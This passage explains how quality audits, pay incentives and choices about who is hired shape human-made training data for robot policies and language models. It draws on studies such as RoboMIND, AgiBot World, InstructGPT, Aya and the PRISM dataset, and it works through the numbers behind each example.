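Suppose an operator fumbles 5 percent of grasps in the first six hours of a shift and 15 percent in the last two. The fumble rate for the whole day is 7.5 percent, and a policy that samples from what it learned would reproduce it. Discarding the last two hours would bring the rate back to 5 percent but lose a quarter of the data. To find out whether that is worthwhile, the developer could train one policy on everything and another on the first six hours, then compare them. A developer that already stores the time of each recording could run this test without collecting new data.

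## Quality audits and the behavior they remove

Dropping the last hours of a shift is a crude audit, because it throws out good recordings along with bad ones. Most audits judge items one at a time, and the model learns only from the accepted ones. Workers also find out what gets accepted and adjust, so an audit affects both how people work and which of their work reaches the model.

### An audit as a filter

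Let p(d) be the share of all demonstrations that are of kind d, and let a(d) be the chance that the audit accepts that kind. Its share of the training set is then

q(d) = p(d) a(d) / Σ p(d′) a(d′)

where the sum covers every kind of demonstration. In the sock example, 70 of 100 demonstrators grasped cleanly and 30 fumbled. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 percent of the fumbles and, by mistake, 5 percent of the clean grasps. That leaves 66.5 clean grasps and 6 fumbles on average, so fumbles make up about 8 percent of the training set instead of 30. If the reviewer ignores speed, the clean grasps are as slow or as fast as before.

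Now suppose workers lose pay for each rejection and start closing the gripper very slowly. Fumbles fall to 10 in 100, and the audit reduces them to about 2 percent of the training set. The acceptance rate rises from 72.5 to 87.5 percent, but the robot will now learn to grasp slowly. The acceptance rate would also rise if workers learned to fumble where the camera couldn't see, so the developer can't tell from the rate alone what has changed.

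### Ways of checking

The table compares four common kinds of audit.

| Audit | What it compares | What it tends to miss | How workers can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | A worker's answers with known ones | Carelessness on ordinary items | Take care only with items that look like tests |
| Agreement between workers | Several people's answers to the same item | Mistakes that they share | Give the answer that others will probably give |
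| Expert review | The work with a skilled person's judgment | Whatever the reviewer has no time to examine | Do it the way the reviewer likes |
| Automatic checks | A measurement with a limit, such as whether both hands are in the picture | Anything that the program doesn't measure | Meet the limit, even by moving unnaturally |

High agreement is less reassuring than it looks. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains that raw agreement can overstate reliability, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. If two reviewers each accept 90 percent of recordings at random, they will still agree on 82 percent of them. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

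κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The random reviewers score 0. Two reviewers who also accept 90 percent each, but agree on 90 percent of the recordings, score 0.44.

But kappa can't detect a shortcut that everyone takes. Suppose two raters always choose the longer of two answers, and the longer one comes first half the time. They agree on every item, while chance would produce 50 percent agreement, so their kappa is 1, the maximum. James also warns against treating disagreement as mere noise, since people can legitimately judge differently. A vendor that drops ratings far from the majority's removes those differences before a reward model can learn them.

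Expert review can examine more, but it takes a lot of time. In *RoboMIND*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe checking 107,000 robot demonstrations. Reviewers first looked for obvious technical faults, such as missing frames, then went through the video frame by frame or in slow motion and logged the time and nature of each problem. Watching all 305.5 hours once at half speed would take 611 hours.

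The reviewers could reject a recording for any of eight reasons. Two were problems with the video, namely distorted images and a gripper outside the frame. The others were jerky movement, a shaking arm, needless contact with objects, a collision before the grasp, putting an object in the wrong place, and grasping again after a failed attempt.

A reviewer can see all eight in a single recording, but some faults appear only when someone compares many recordings. The operators were told to place objects at random, but Wu and colleagues suspect that they often didn't. When the researchers tested trained ACT policies, the most common failure was reaching for the wrong place, which accounted for as much as 48 percent of the humanoid robot's failures. If an operator puts the cup in the same convenient spot every time, each recording can pass the review, yet the robot learns little about cups anywhere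 else.

A vendor can enforce any of these checks by refusing to pay for rejected items. That discourages careless work, but it also discourages unusual work that a reviewer might misjudge. Suppose reviewers accept 95 percent of demonstrations that use the standard method and 80 percent of those that use an equally good but unfamiliar one. If both methods take the same time, the unfamiliar one pays about 16 percent less per hour, so workers have a reason to drop it.

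Vendors can also punish the wrong people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* covers Business Insider's review of 85 project documents that the vendor Scale AI had left open to anyone with a link. Some files labeled workers as cheating, and some listed people the company had banned by mistake.

### Spilled coffee and slow quilts

At Encord, operators are the first to audit their own recordings. Fernando Flores deletes the ones in which he spills something. "Typically, we don't want any mistakes," he told the Miami Herald. He also described a looser limit, under which a recording is no good if it has "more than three consecutive mistakes within a 15-second window". An operator who misses the handle of a pot twice and then grasps it might therefore keep the recording.

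Because Flores deletes the spills himself, a client can't tell from the finished data how often they happened. Encord's head of robotics learning, Vineeth Velmurugan, said that data from people steering robots will help the machines learn to correct mistakes. That will depend on how many corrected mistakes the operators keep in the data. Flores also moves the mug and changes the objects around the coffee maker, so the robot learns to pour in more than one arrangement.

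A reporter for Jingxiang Studio took a trial shift as a demonstrator in China in June 2026, and the news site 36Kr published the account. The instructions were to move slowly, not to shake quilts or swing towels, and to vary the positions of objects. Reaching 18,000 usable seconds of footage (five hours) earned a bonus of 50 yuan (about $7).

The table separates the likely purposes of the rules at the two workplaces.

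| Rule | Mainly helps | Likely effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Move slowly | The cameras, by reducing blur | It moves slowly too |
| Don't shake quilts or swing towels | The cameras, since flying cloth blurs and can hide the hands | It never sees the quickest way to spread a quilt |
| Vary the positions of objects | The learner | It copes better with new arrangements |
| Delete spills | The learner, by removing bad pours | It has no spill to copy, and no example of what to do after one |
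| Allow at most three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds | The learner, by removing long struggles | It may see some brief recoveries |

Moving slowly can help the learner as well as the cameras. In RoboMIND, some robots failed to close the gripper, and Wu and colleagues think the operators had probably closed it too fast during demonstrations. At 30 images a second, closing the gripper in 0.2 seconds leaves only six images to learn from, compared with 18 if it takes 0.6 seconds. The researchers suggest telling operators to slow down at that moment, which would slow the robot less elsewhere than telling them to do everything slowly.

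The bonus rewards usable footage, not finished chores or variety, and only up to the threshold. A worker who has 15,000 usable seconds and an hour left needs 3,000 more, which leaves little time for breaks or rejected clips. A worker with 10,000 seconds at that point can't reach the threshold and has no reason to try.

The bonus can also discourage workers from varying the objects as instructed. Suppose a worker records 100-second clips and spends 20 seconds off camera rearranging things between them. That worker needs six hours to reach the bonus, while one who leaves everything in place and starts the next clip at once needs five. Unless someone checks for variety across clips, workers earn the bonus sooner by ignoring the rule that most helps the robot.

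### The cost of deleting every slip

Suppose demonstrators attempt a task 1,000 times. Nothing goes wrong in 800 of the attempts. The other 200 contain a slip, and in 150 of those the demonstrator recovers and finishes the task.

From 1,000 attempts, a reviewer who rejects every slip keeps 800 recordings and discards all 150 that show a recovery. A reviewer who checks only whether the task was complete at the end keeps 950, of which about 16 percent contain a recovery. The strict rule also costs the vendor more, because supplying 1,000 accepted recordings takes 1,250 attempts instead of about 1,053.

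If a policy never learns to recover, every slip ends in failure. The argument for strictness is that a model copies the slip along with the recovery, so a policy trained on clean recordings might well slip less often. But suppose a policy trained on all 950 recordings slips in 20 percent of its attempts and recovers from three quarters of these slips, as the people did. It succeeds 95 percent of the time. A policy trained on the clean recordings that never recovers would have to slip in only 5 percent of its attempts to match that.

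If someone marks when the slip happened, developers can train on the movements that followed and leave out the ones that caused it, rather than choose between these policies. This takes more work than deleting the recording and is possible only if the demonstrator kept it.

A robot can pick up a dropped sock and carry on, but it can't put spilled coffee back in the cup. Wiping up is a separate task that a client would have to order. Deleting spills therefore deprives Encord's clients of fewer lessons than deleting missed grasps would.

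### How small errors compound

Recoveries matter more in long tasks because, as the Counter-Strike paper noted, a cloned policy's small errors compound. The underlying problem is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy gets into.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad it can get. Let e be the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action at any one step, measured in the situations that demonstrators visit. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each bad step cost at most 1. The expected extra cost of the cloned policy is then at most of order

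eT²

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT² is 100, so every step could be a bad one. T is squared because a mistake at step t can spoil the remaining T − t steps, and adding up e(T − t) over the whole task gives about eT²/2.

If the policy can get back on course right away, each mistake costs about one step. The extra cost is then of order

eT

which is 1 in the example. If getting back takes five steps, the cost is about 5.

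The first bound is only an upper limit, so an exact example is useful. Suppose the policy makes its first mistake with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers. Over 100 steps, it has a 63 percent chance of making a mistake and spends an average of 37 steps off course. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly triples that average, to 114. A policy that recovers at once would average one bad step in the shorter task and two in the longer one.

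Real tasks are often more forgiving than this. A hand that drifts a few millimetres on its way to a towel will usually still reach it. Keeping demonstrators' recoveries also doesn't guarantee the lower bound, because the policy has to learn what to do after its own mistakes, which may differ from a person's. For example, someone in a hurry might drop a cup, while a robot might misjudge how far away the cup is. One remedy is to train on people's corrections of the robot's mistakes, as in *I3L*.

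### Data sets that keep recoveries

Some developers keep imperfect recordings on purpose. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Ren et al., 2025) describes more than a million recordings made by skilled operators on about 100 robots. When an operator dropped something but still finished the task, the researchers kept the recording and noted what had gone wrong and when. These recoveries make up about one percent of the data, or some 10,000 recordings.

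AGIBOT, the Chinese robot maker behind the project, has continued the practice in its 2026 data set. AGIBOT says one part of the data set marks 5,795 stretches when the robot was in an error state and 10,684 when a person intervened. Researchers can use these labels to train a system to recognize errors or predict when a robot needs help.

RoboMIND's reviewers rejected repeated grasps, so its main set should contain few recoveries by grasping again. Wu and colleagues released 5,000 failed attempts separately, each labeled with its cause, and suggest using them to train a failure detector or as examples of what not to do. These recordings can teach a system to recognize a dropped carrot, but a recording that ends with the carrot on the floor doesn't show how to pick it up.

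Neither project measured what its failures or recoveries add to a trained policy. Bu and colleagues did measure the effect of checking, though only on one task, table wiping. They trained one policy on 528 recordings that had passed their quality control and another on 482 unchecked ones. The first scored 0.18 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for unfinished work. They describe the checked set as the smaller one, but by their own counts it was larger, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

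Bu and colleagues also observed a robot copying a habit from its demonstrators. The trained policy paused for a long time before it began to move, and the people who checked the recordings had already complained of too much idle time in them. The demonstrators' pauses had passed the initial check for faults such as missing frames, and the researchers recognized their importance only after the robot had copied them. They then changed the instructions for operators and cut the idle stretches from the data.

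*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that clean successes do not teach recovery. It tested robots on four tasks (putting a brush in a cup, sweeping a table, placing a round disk and stacking cubes), starting each test either from the normal position or from one in which something had already gone wrong. A policy trained on 50 successful demonstrations per task completed 37.5 percent of the tests that started normally and none of the others. Adding 300 videos of people successfully doing the tasks with their own hands raised completion of the normal tests to 45 percent, but the policy still completed none of the tests that required recovery.

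When the researchers added 300 filmed recoveries instead, the robot recovered in 5 percent of the brush tests and 10 percent of the sweeping tests. Human hands and robot grippers move differently, so video alone taught the robot little. Their full method also uses 50 recoveries recorded on the robot. The robot learns when to correct a movement and by how much from the films, and which way to move from the robot recordings. Combining the two worked better than using the robot's recoveries alone.

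The researchers staged these failures. People arranged the objects as if something had gone wrong and recorded only the recovery, so the data contained no slip for the robot to copy. They produced about ten times as many usable recoveries per hour by hand as by steering a robot. A vendor could order recoveries this way, but it would have to decide which failures to stage, whereas accidents during ordinary work include failures that nobody thought of.

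Other teams have built recovery into training. A team in an assembly contest, described in *RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026* (2026), used 600 simulated and 400 real recordings to teach its robot to correct small misalignments and to back off and try again after a failed grasp. It also had the robot plan 20 movements at a time instead of 50, so the robot would look again sooner. *RaC* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, first trained a policy on ordinary demonstrations and then on recordings of people stepping in to recover from its errors. On tasks that included hanging a shirt and sealing a container, the policy beat the best earlier method with a tenth of the data-collection time. Success rose with the number of recoveries the robot made.

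These methods change the operator's job. In *Recova* (2026), the robot works alone, and a recovery policy tries to fix its mistakes before anyone intervenes. If a human has to intervene twice in a row on the same task, the operator demonstrates the whole task once. One person can therefore look after several robots and spends much less time repeating what the robot can already do.

The evidence that policies need examples of recovery is fairly strong, but most of it concerns recoveries that researchers planned or that began with the robot's own errors. It doesn't show how much a developer loses when someone like Flores deletes an accidental slip. A developer could measure this by training one policy on the 950 completed attempts in the example and another on 950 clean ones, then testing both from normal and failed starts.

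If a developer paid extra for recoveries, workers could earn the bonus by dropping things on purpose, and the recordings would include those drops. The developer would have to cut them out or pay people to begin from a staged failure.

### Golden questions and bonuses

When workers rate answers rather than move objects, a company can hide golden questions among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to people who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyzed this arrangement in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* using a principal-agent model, the kind Holmström and Milgrom used to study jobs with measurable and unmeasurable parts.

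The company first announces the terms. The worker then chooses a level of effort, θ, that the company can't see. The company estimates θ from the worker's answers to n golden questions. The worker gets a base payment, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

In one version of the model, a rater judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer. The chance that this rater picks the first answer is then

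θp + (1 − θ)/2

If the first answer is plainly better, p is 1 and the formula becomes (1 + θ)/2. A rater who gets 90 percent of such questions right has an estimated effort of 0.8. But if careful people are evenly split, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 50 percent whatever the effort, so a golden question with such a debatable answer can't be used to measure the rater's care.

The analysis assumes that workers dislike risk, that each additional bit of effort is harder for them than the last, and that the company gains less from each further improvement in quality. It also assumes that workers treat golden questions and ordinary ones alike. The researchers point out that workers may be able to game the golden questions if there are only a few.

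Under these assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that some contract can get workers to choose exactly the effort the company would want if it could see and control it. The price is that the bonus remains partly a matter of luck. The variance of the test result, which measures how uncertain it is, shrinks only in proportion to

1/√(n log n)

and in the worst case no contract that brings about the same effort can do better. The company's loss from not seeing the effort shrinks at least as fast. Going from 25 golden questions to 100 reduces this quantity by a factor of about 2.4.

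If workers' effort were fixed, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially as the company added golden questions. It persists because workers adjust their effort to the test. Suppose the bonus requires 80 percent correct answers. With ten golden questions, a worker who is right 90 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of getting it. With 100 questions, the same worker is almost certain to pass and can relax to 85 percent accuracy, which again gives about a 93 percent chance. The company can raise the threshold to keep accuracy at 90 percent, but then careful workers will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck.

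The researchers recommend choosing golden questions that have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They propose using an existing reward model to select the items on which it has the highest confidence, with experts checking the selection if necessary. In most of the six data sets they examined, the model's judgments matched people's on more than 90 percent of the items in its most confident tenth.

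They then tried such questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. For comparison, they used a common attention check that tells people which option to select. For each type of check, they split participants into those who got every check right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the ordinary questions. The gap was larger with the realistic golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters.

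The larger gap doesn't show that realistic questions also influence behavior more, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. A better test can separate careful people from careless ones without changing how either group behaves. The comparison varied the type of question and not the bonus, so it supports the advice on choosing questions but doesn't test the bonus's effect.

If the reward model that chooses the golden questions has learned to favor long answers, some of the items it is most confident about may be ones where the preferred answer is simply longer. Raters who also favor long answers would pass more easily and collect the bonus. Experts could prevent this by including questions on which the shorter answer is clearly better.

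### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

An audit fails outright when too few people check too much work. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore recounts an Inc. magazine investigation into Bulba Experts, a Scale AI program that supplied training data to Google and was supposed to employ specialists. According to internal documents, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, wrong information and chatbot-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024.

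Many of them still got paid. A former manager of the review queue said people could submit garbage because "there weren't enough people to track them down". The manager also said the department that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" on the team. Scale had not verified that contributors held the degrees the client required. Some of the contributors it caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a computer's location.

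This probably spread because gibberish can pay more than honest work. Suppose a genuine answer takes an hour, gibberish takes three minutes, and each accepted item pays the same. A spammer can submit 20 items in the time an honest worker needs for one, so even if reviewers catch half of them, the spammer earns ten times as much. Reviewers would have to catch more than 95 percent before honest work paid better. A ban can stop a spammer much sooner, but only if the person can't return under another name.

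AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Scale's platform Outlier. Account sales weaken any audit that relies on past performance, because a good record on golden questions stays with the account, and the buyer may be far less careful than the person who earned it.

Scale's spokesperson said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The claim about safeguards could be true even if spammers got paid, because a company can pay for an item and still remove it before delivery. The former workers' accounts are good evidence that the check before payment failed, but they can't show how much spam passed the later check or whether Google trained a model on any of it.

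Gibberish is probably the least dangerous part, since a reviewer or simple software can recognize it quickly. Catching a wrong fact in a fluent answer takes an expert, and the program lacked experts.

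## Who is hired to demonstrate

An audit can only filter what workers produce, so the data also depend on who the workers are. Descriptions of AI training workers usually list demographics such as age, sex and nationality, and each of these can be a proxy for several factors that affect a model in different ways.

Workers' opinions matter most when they rate responses to questions that have no right answer. Their dialect affects which words they write and which insults they recognize, and their expertise affects whether they notice that a fluent answer is wrong. When a camera or motion sensor records the work, their height, reach and hands also affect the data. A vendor that replaces students in Manila with lawyers in Manila changes the expertise of its workforce but perhaps not the dialect of English its workers speak.

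### What developers disclose

Five well-known data sets show how much developers tell the public about their workers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who rated Anthropic's early chatbots. Volunteers wrote the example conversations in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) and the questions and answers in the *Aya Dataset* (2024), which covers 65 languages. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) contains 76,000 successful demonstrations on robot arms.

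| Data set | Contributors | Where they come from | How the developers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 40 contractors | Of 18 who gave a nationality, 4 were Filipino, 4 Bangladeshi and 3 American | Tests of writing and of agreement with researchers |
| Anthropic | About 20 people produced some 80% of the early data | United States, for the workers from Mechanical Turk | Spot-checks of their writing |
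| OpenAssistant | More than 13,000 volunteers | Worldwide, writing in 35 languages | Open to volunteers |
| Aya | 2,997 registered users | 119 countries, with the most users in India | Open to anyone fluent in a language |
| DROID | 50 data collectors | 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe | Drawn from the participating research groups |

The total for InstructGPT comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), and the total for OpenAssistant comes from *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

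Data on age and gender often cover only the people who chose to provide them. At OpenAI, 19 workers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen of them were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had at least an undergraduate degree. The numbers of men and women were about equal. About 2 percent of OpenAssistant's volunteers, 270 people, filled in a form announced on the project's chat server. Of these, 89 percent were men, and the median age was 26. Aya asked everyone at registration and found that 68 percent were men and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. But many people who register for a volunteer project write very little, so men's share of the text may be much higher or lower than 68 percent.

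Survey categories can also mislead. Ten of the 19 OpenAI workers called themselves Southeast Asian, although only four gave their nationality as Filipino and none named another Southeast Asian country. The form had no option for South Asians, so the Bangladeshi workers probably chose the closest option.

### A few people write most of it

The number of contributors is a poor measure of how many people a model learns from. In Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80 percent of the data when Bai and colleagues began to check their work. Köpf and colleagues warn that a few "power users" wrote a large part of OpenAssistant, so these users' values and interests probably count for more than other people's.

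Aya is the most extreme case. Its median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything. In Zulu and Sindhi, one volunteer wrote everything in each. Supervised fine-tuning on this data would teach a model that person's vocabulary, favorite topics and mistakes as though they belonged to the whole language. Another contributor misunderstood the format and supplied 3,684 items in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that each contained the start of a text and its continuation instead of a question and an answer.

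Aya's organizers used peer review, but a sole Zulu contributor has no other Zulu speaker to correct a misunderstanding. Organizers can find this problem by counting contributors per language, without knowing anyone's age or sex.

To test whether hiring affected a model, a developer would need to know who made each item, what that person was like and on what terms they worked. The survey of OpenAI's workers was anonymous, so nobody can match its answers to the work. *DROID* stores a code for the person who made each recording, so researchers could repeat Geva and colleagues' test by holding back one collector's demonstrations. Its metadata do not include the collector's age, height, hand size or pay.

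Some developers disclose more. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind gives the age, gender, ethnicity, household income, education and sexual orientation of its raters. All of them lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81 percent were white. Papers on robot data sets tend to give less detail. *RH20T* (2023) describes its demonstrators only as "tens of volunteers" who needed less than an hour of training on average.

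### Hiring people who agree

OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. It gave applicants prompts and answers, some violent, sexual or political, and asked them to mark the sensitive ones. Applicants also ranked several answers to the same question and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the applicants' markings and rankings with their own and scored the replies from 1 to 7. The cutoffs were roughly 75 percent agreement and a score of 6. The researchers also asked which topics and cultural groups applicants felt able to judge, and considered the answers when choosing the team.

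Hiring applicants based on how often they agree with the researchers can change the mix of opinions in a workforce, even if the test never asks about opinions. Suppose half of the applicants would agree with the researchers on 85 percent of items and the other half on 65 percent. If applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 items to be hired, those in the first group have a 93 percent chance of passing and those in the second have a 25 percent chance. The first group would then make up 79 percent of those hired.

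That is an improvement if the other applicants disagreed out of carelessness. If they disagreed because they have a different idea of what is offensive, the test removes that idea from the data. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to the opinions in the ratings, since a Filipino contractor who passed the test may think more like an OpenAI researcher than like most Filipinos.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the chatbot would also judge its answers well, so they checked workers' writing and let them decide what "helpful" meant. These workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. If each of two answers is equally likely to be chosen, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0.26. The data therefore contain more of the workers' own judgment and more of their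 errors.

The restriction to US workers was based on weak evidence. Bai and colleagues had also tried workers from other countries and thought those workers' data was considerably worse, but they had only spot-checked it, not compared it systematically.

### The opinions of a trained model

In the best-known study of opinions in language models, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put questions from US opinion surveys to nine models. They compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of Americans who chose it. The score for one question is

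1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, and W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the people's. Suppose there are four possible answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everybody says "a great deal". A model that always picks the second answer scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

The table compares two OpenAI models. Davinci had learned only from internet text, while text-davinci-003 had also learned from human feedback.

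| Group of Americans | Similarity to davinci | Similarity to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model with human feedback was less similar to every group than the model without it, though people often summarize this result by saying that human feedback made the model liberal. Similarity fell least for liberals, by 0.053, compared with 0.111 for the very conservative. By income, davinci was closest to the poorest group and text-davinci-003 to the richest.

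Much of the drop probably occurred because text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 percent of the probability to one answer on most questions. On a question with two possible answers that people split 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores only 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as almost a caricature of liberals, with 99 percent approval of Joe Biden. Training toward a reward model can make answers this one-sided because it amplifies small majorities among raters.

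The opinions of text-davinci-003 were closest to those of groups that roughly match the young, well-educated workers surveyed for InstructGPT. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the opinions came from these workers, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models or what data it used. OpenAI's instructions to workers and the tests it used to select them could have had the same effect. A model from AI21 Labs, also tuned with human feedback, still resembled models trained on internet text, so such feedback does not always move opinions in this direction.

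### How much groups differ

Who is hired could affect a model's opinions only if different groups of people prefer different answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected data for studying this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from many countries, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants held 8,011 conversations with language models, often on controversial subjects, and scored the replies. A code links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, whereas the survey of InstructGPT's workers has no such link.

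The answer seems to depend on the task. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) ranked 28 models using conversations with, and judgments from, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Preferences differed more by age than by any other trait, and some models ranked much higher with one age group than with another. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and would benefit if developers wanted more representative samples.

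*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found little difference by nationality, age or gender in how often people preferred an action that showed a particular character trait. The researchers asked 550 people which of two actions was better in everyday situations, and ten people judged each situation.

However, group averages can hide differences between groups on individual questions. If older people favor being blunt at work and younger people favor it at home, both groups may choose the blunt action equally often overall.

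### Models trained on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to the trained model. They paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to questions related to gender. The chatbot had no safety training. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men found the answers less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than white participants did.

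The researchers then trained a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from the groups they compared. They used direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better-rated of two answers without a separate reward model. They repeated this with seven models and used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

| Ratings used in training | Quality measured | Difference in score |
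|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, and the difference between women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that reduction.

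Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, but models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. A likely reason is that raters who are satisfied with ordinary answers provide less training signal for better ones. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Its ratings agreed with human experts in 85 percent of cases, but if they are closer to liberals' standards, a model trained on liberals' ratings has an advantage.

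How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, using the majority verdict lowered it by 0.158, and using only unanimous verdicts lowered it by 0.039. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the answers, so requiring unanimity discarded most of the data, which may partly explain the smaller reduction. A vendor that hires a varied workforce and then takes a majority vote could therefore lose much of the benefit of that variety.

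*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes a more extreme experiment. The researchers trained one copy of a model to prefer Democratic answers and another to prefer Republican answers, using survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They then gave both copies posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one case, the Democratic copy excused the writer and blamed their employer, while the Republican copy defended the workplace's policy.

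Although the copies were trained on survey questions, they differed in the personal advice they gave, so opinions can spread to a new kind of task. But the researchers chose this example from the ten posts with the largest gaps, and typical differences would be smaller. They also trained each copy on its group's most common answer, even though real workers in either party would have disagreed with one another.

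### Small differences and a shifted average

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) provides the main evidence against worrying about demographics. Hu and Collier examined ten data sets in which people had judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and found that those people's traits never explained more than 10.6 percent of the variation in the judgments. Differences between the texts usually explained far more, and much of the variation remained unexplained. For comparison, similar traits explained about 72 percent of the variation in whom Americans voted for in 2012.

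The comparison with voting exaggerates the contrast, because the voting data included people's political attitudes and behavior as well as their demographics. The highest figure for judging texts also came from a data set with such information. Still, a company clearly learns little from a worker's age and sex about how that person will rate a particular text. Hu and Collier also cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), who warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each member.

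This does not contradict the experiments that found a shift in trained models. Suppose two equally large groups rate how toxic some texts are, and their averages differ by d. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of s, the share of the variation that group membership explains is

(d/2)² / (s² + (d/2)²)

With s = 1 and d = 0.4, this is 3.8 percent, so knowing someone's group hardly helps to predict a single rating. But a company that hires only from one group gets an average 0.4 points away from what the other group would have given. More ratings from the same group would not remove this systematic error. It may also be unclear which group is wrong.

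Training on preferences can enlarge a small difference between groups of raters. Suppose 55 percent of raters in one group prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, compared with 45 percent in another. Group membership then explains 1 percent of the variation in their choices. A reward model fitted to the first group scores the blunt answer 0.2 points higher than the gentle one, while a model fitted to the second scores it 0.2 points lower. A chatbot trained on the first model's scores would tend to be blunt, and one trained on the second's would tend to be gentle.

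Because demographics have only a small effect, individual habits matter more than a balance of ages or nationalities when a company relies on 20 people. Suppose members of the same group differ in how strictly they rate, with a standard deviation of half a point. The average ratings of two teams of 20 from that group would typically differ by about 0.16 points, even if each team produced a million ratings. Demographically balanced teams of 20 would still have this problem. Ali and colleagues avoided it by collecting only a few ratings from each of more than a thousand people.

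### First language and dialect

Language has a more direct effect than opinion, because people can't object to an insult they don't recognize. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which people in the United States marked hateful tweets. Those whose first language was not English marked significantly fewer tweets as hateful. People also gave different answers when the questions appeared on one screen rather than two, so a developer that finds a difference between two vendors should check the vendors' software before attributing it to the workers' English.

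In a study that Beck reviews, Al Kuwatly and colleagues (2020) trained separate models on native and non-native English speakers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks. The models trained on native speakers' judgments caught a larger share of the attacks. This is one of the clearest cases of a worker's background affecting what a model learns, although these models only sorted comments and did not write anything.

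Native speakers of one variety of a language can misjudge another. Beck cites Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that models rated statements in African American English as more toxic than other statements. When the researchers asked annotators to consider the writer's dialect and likely background, the annotators marked fewer statements as toxic. A company can therefore reduce some of these misjudgments through its instructions, without replacing annotators.

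Beck points out that ordinary testing can miss these errors when the test data contains the same kind of mistake as the training data. If a vendor's workers overlook certain insults when labeling the training data, they will overlook them in the test data too, and the model will appear accurate.

### Where "delve" comes from

Chatbots overuse some formal words, most famously "delve". A popular theory is that they picked up these words from workers in African countries such as Nigeria and Kenya, where the words are more common in formal English.

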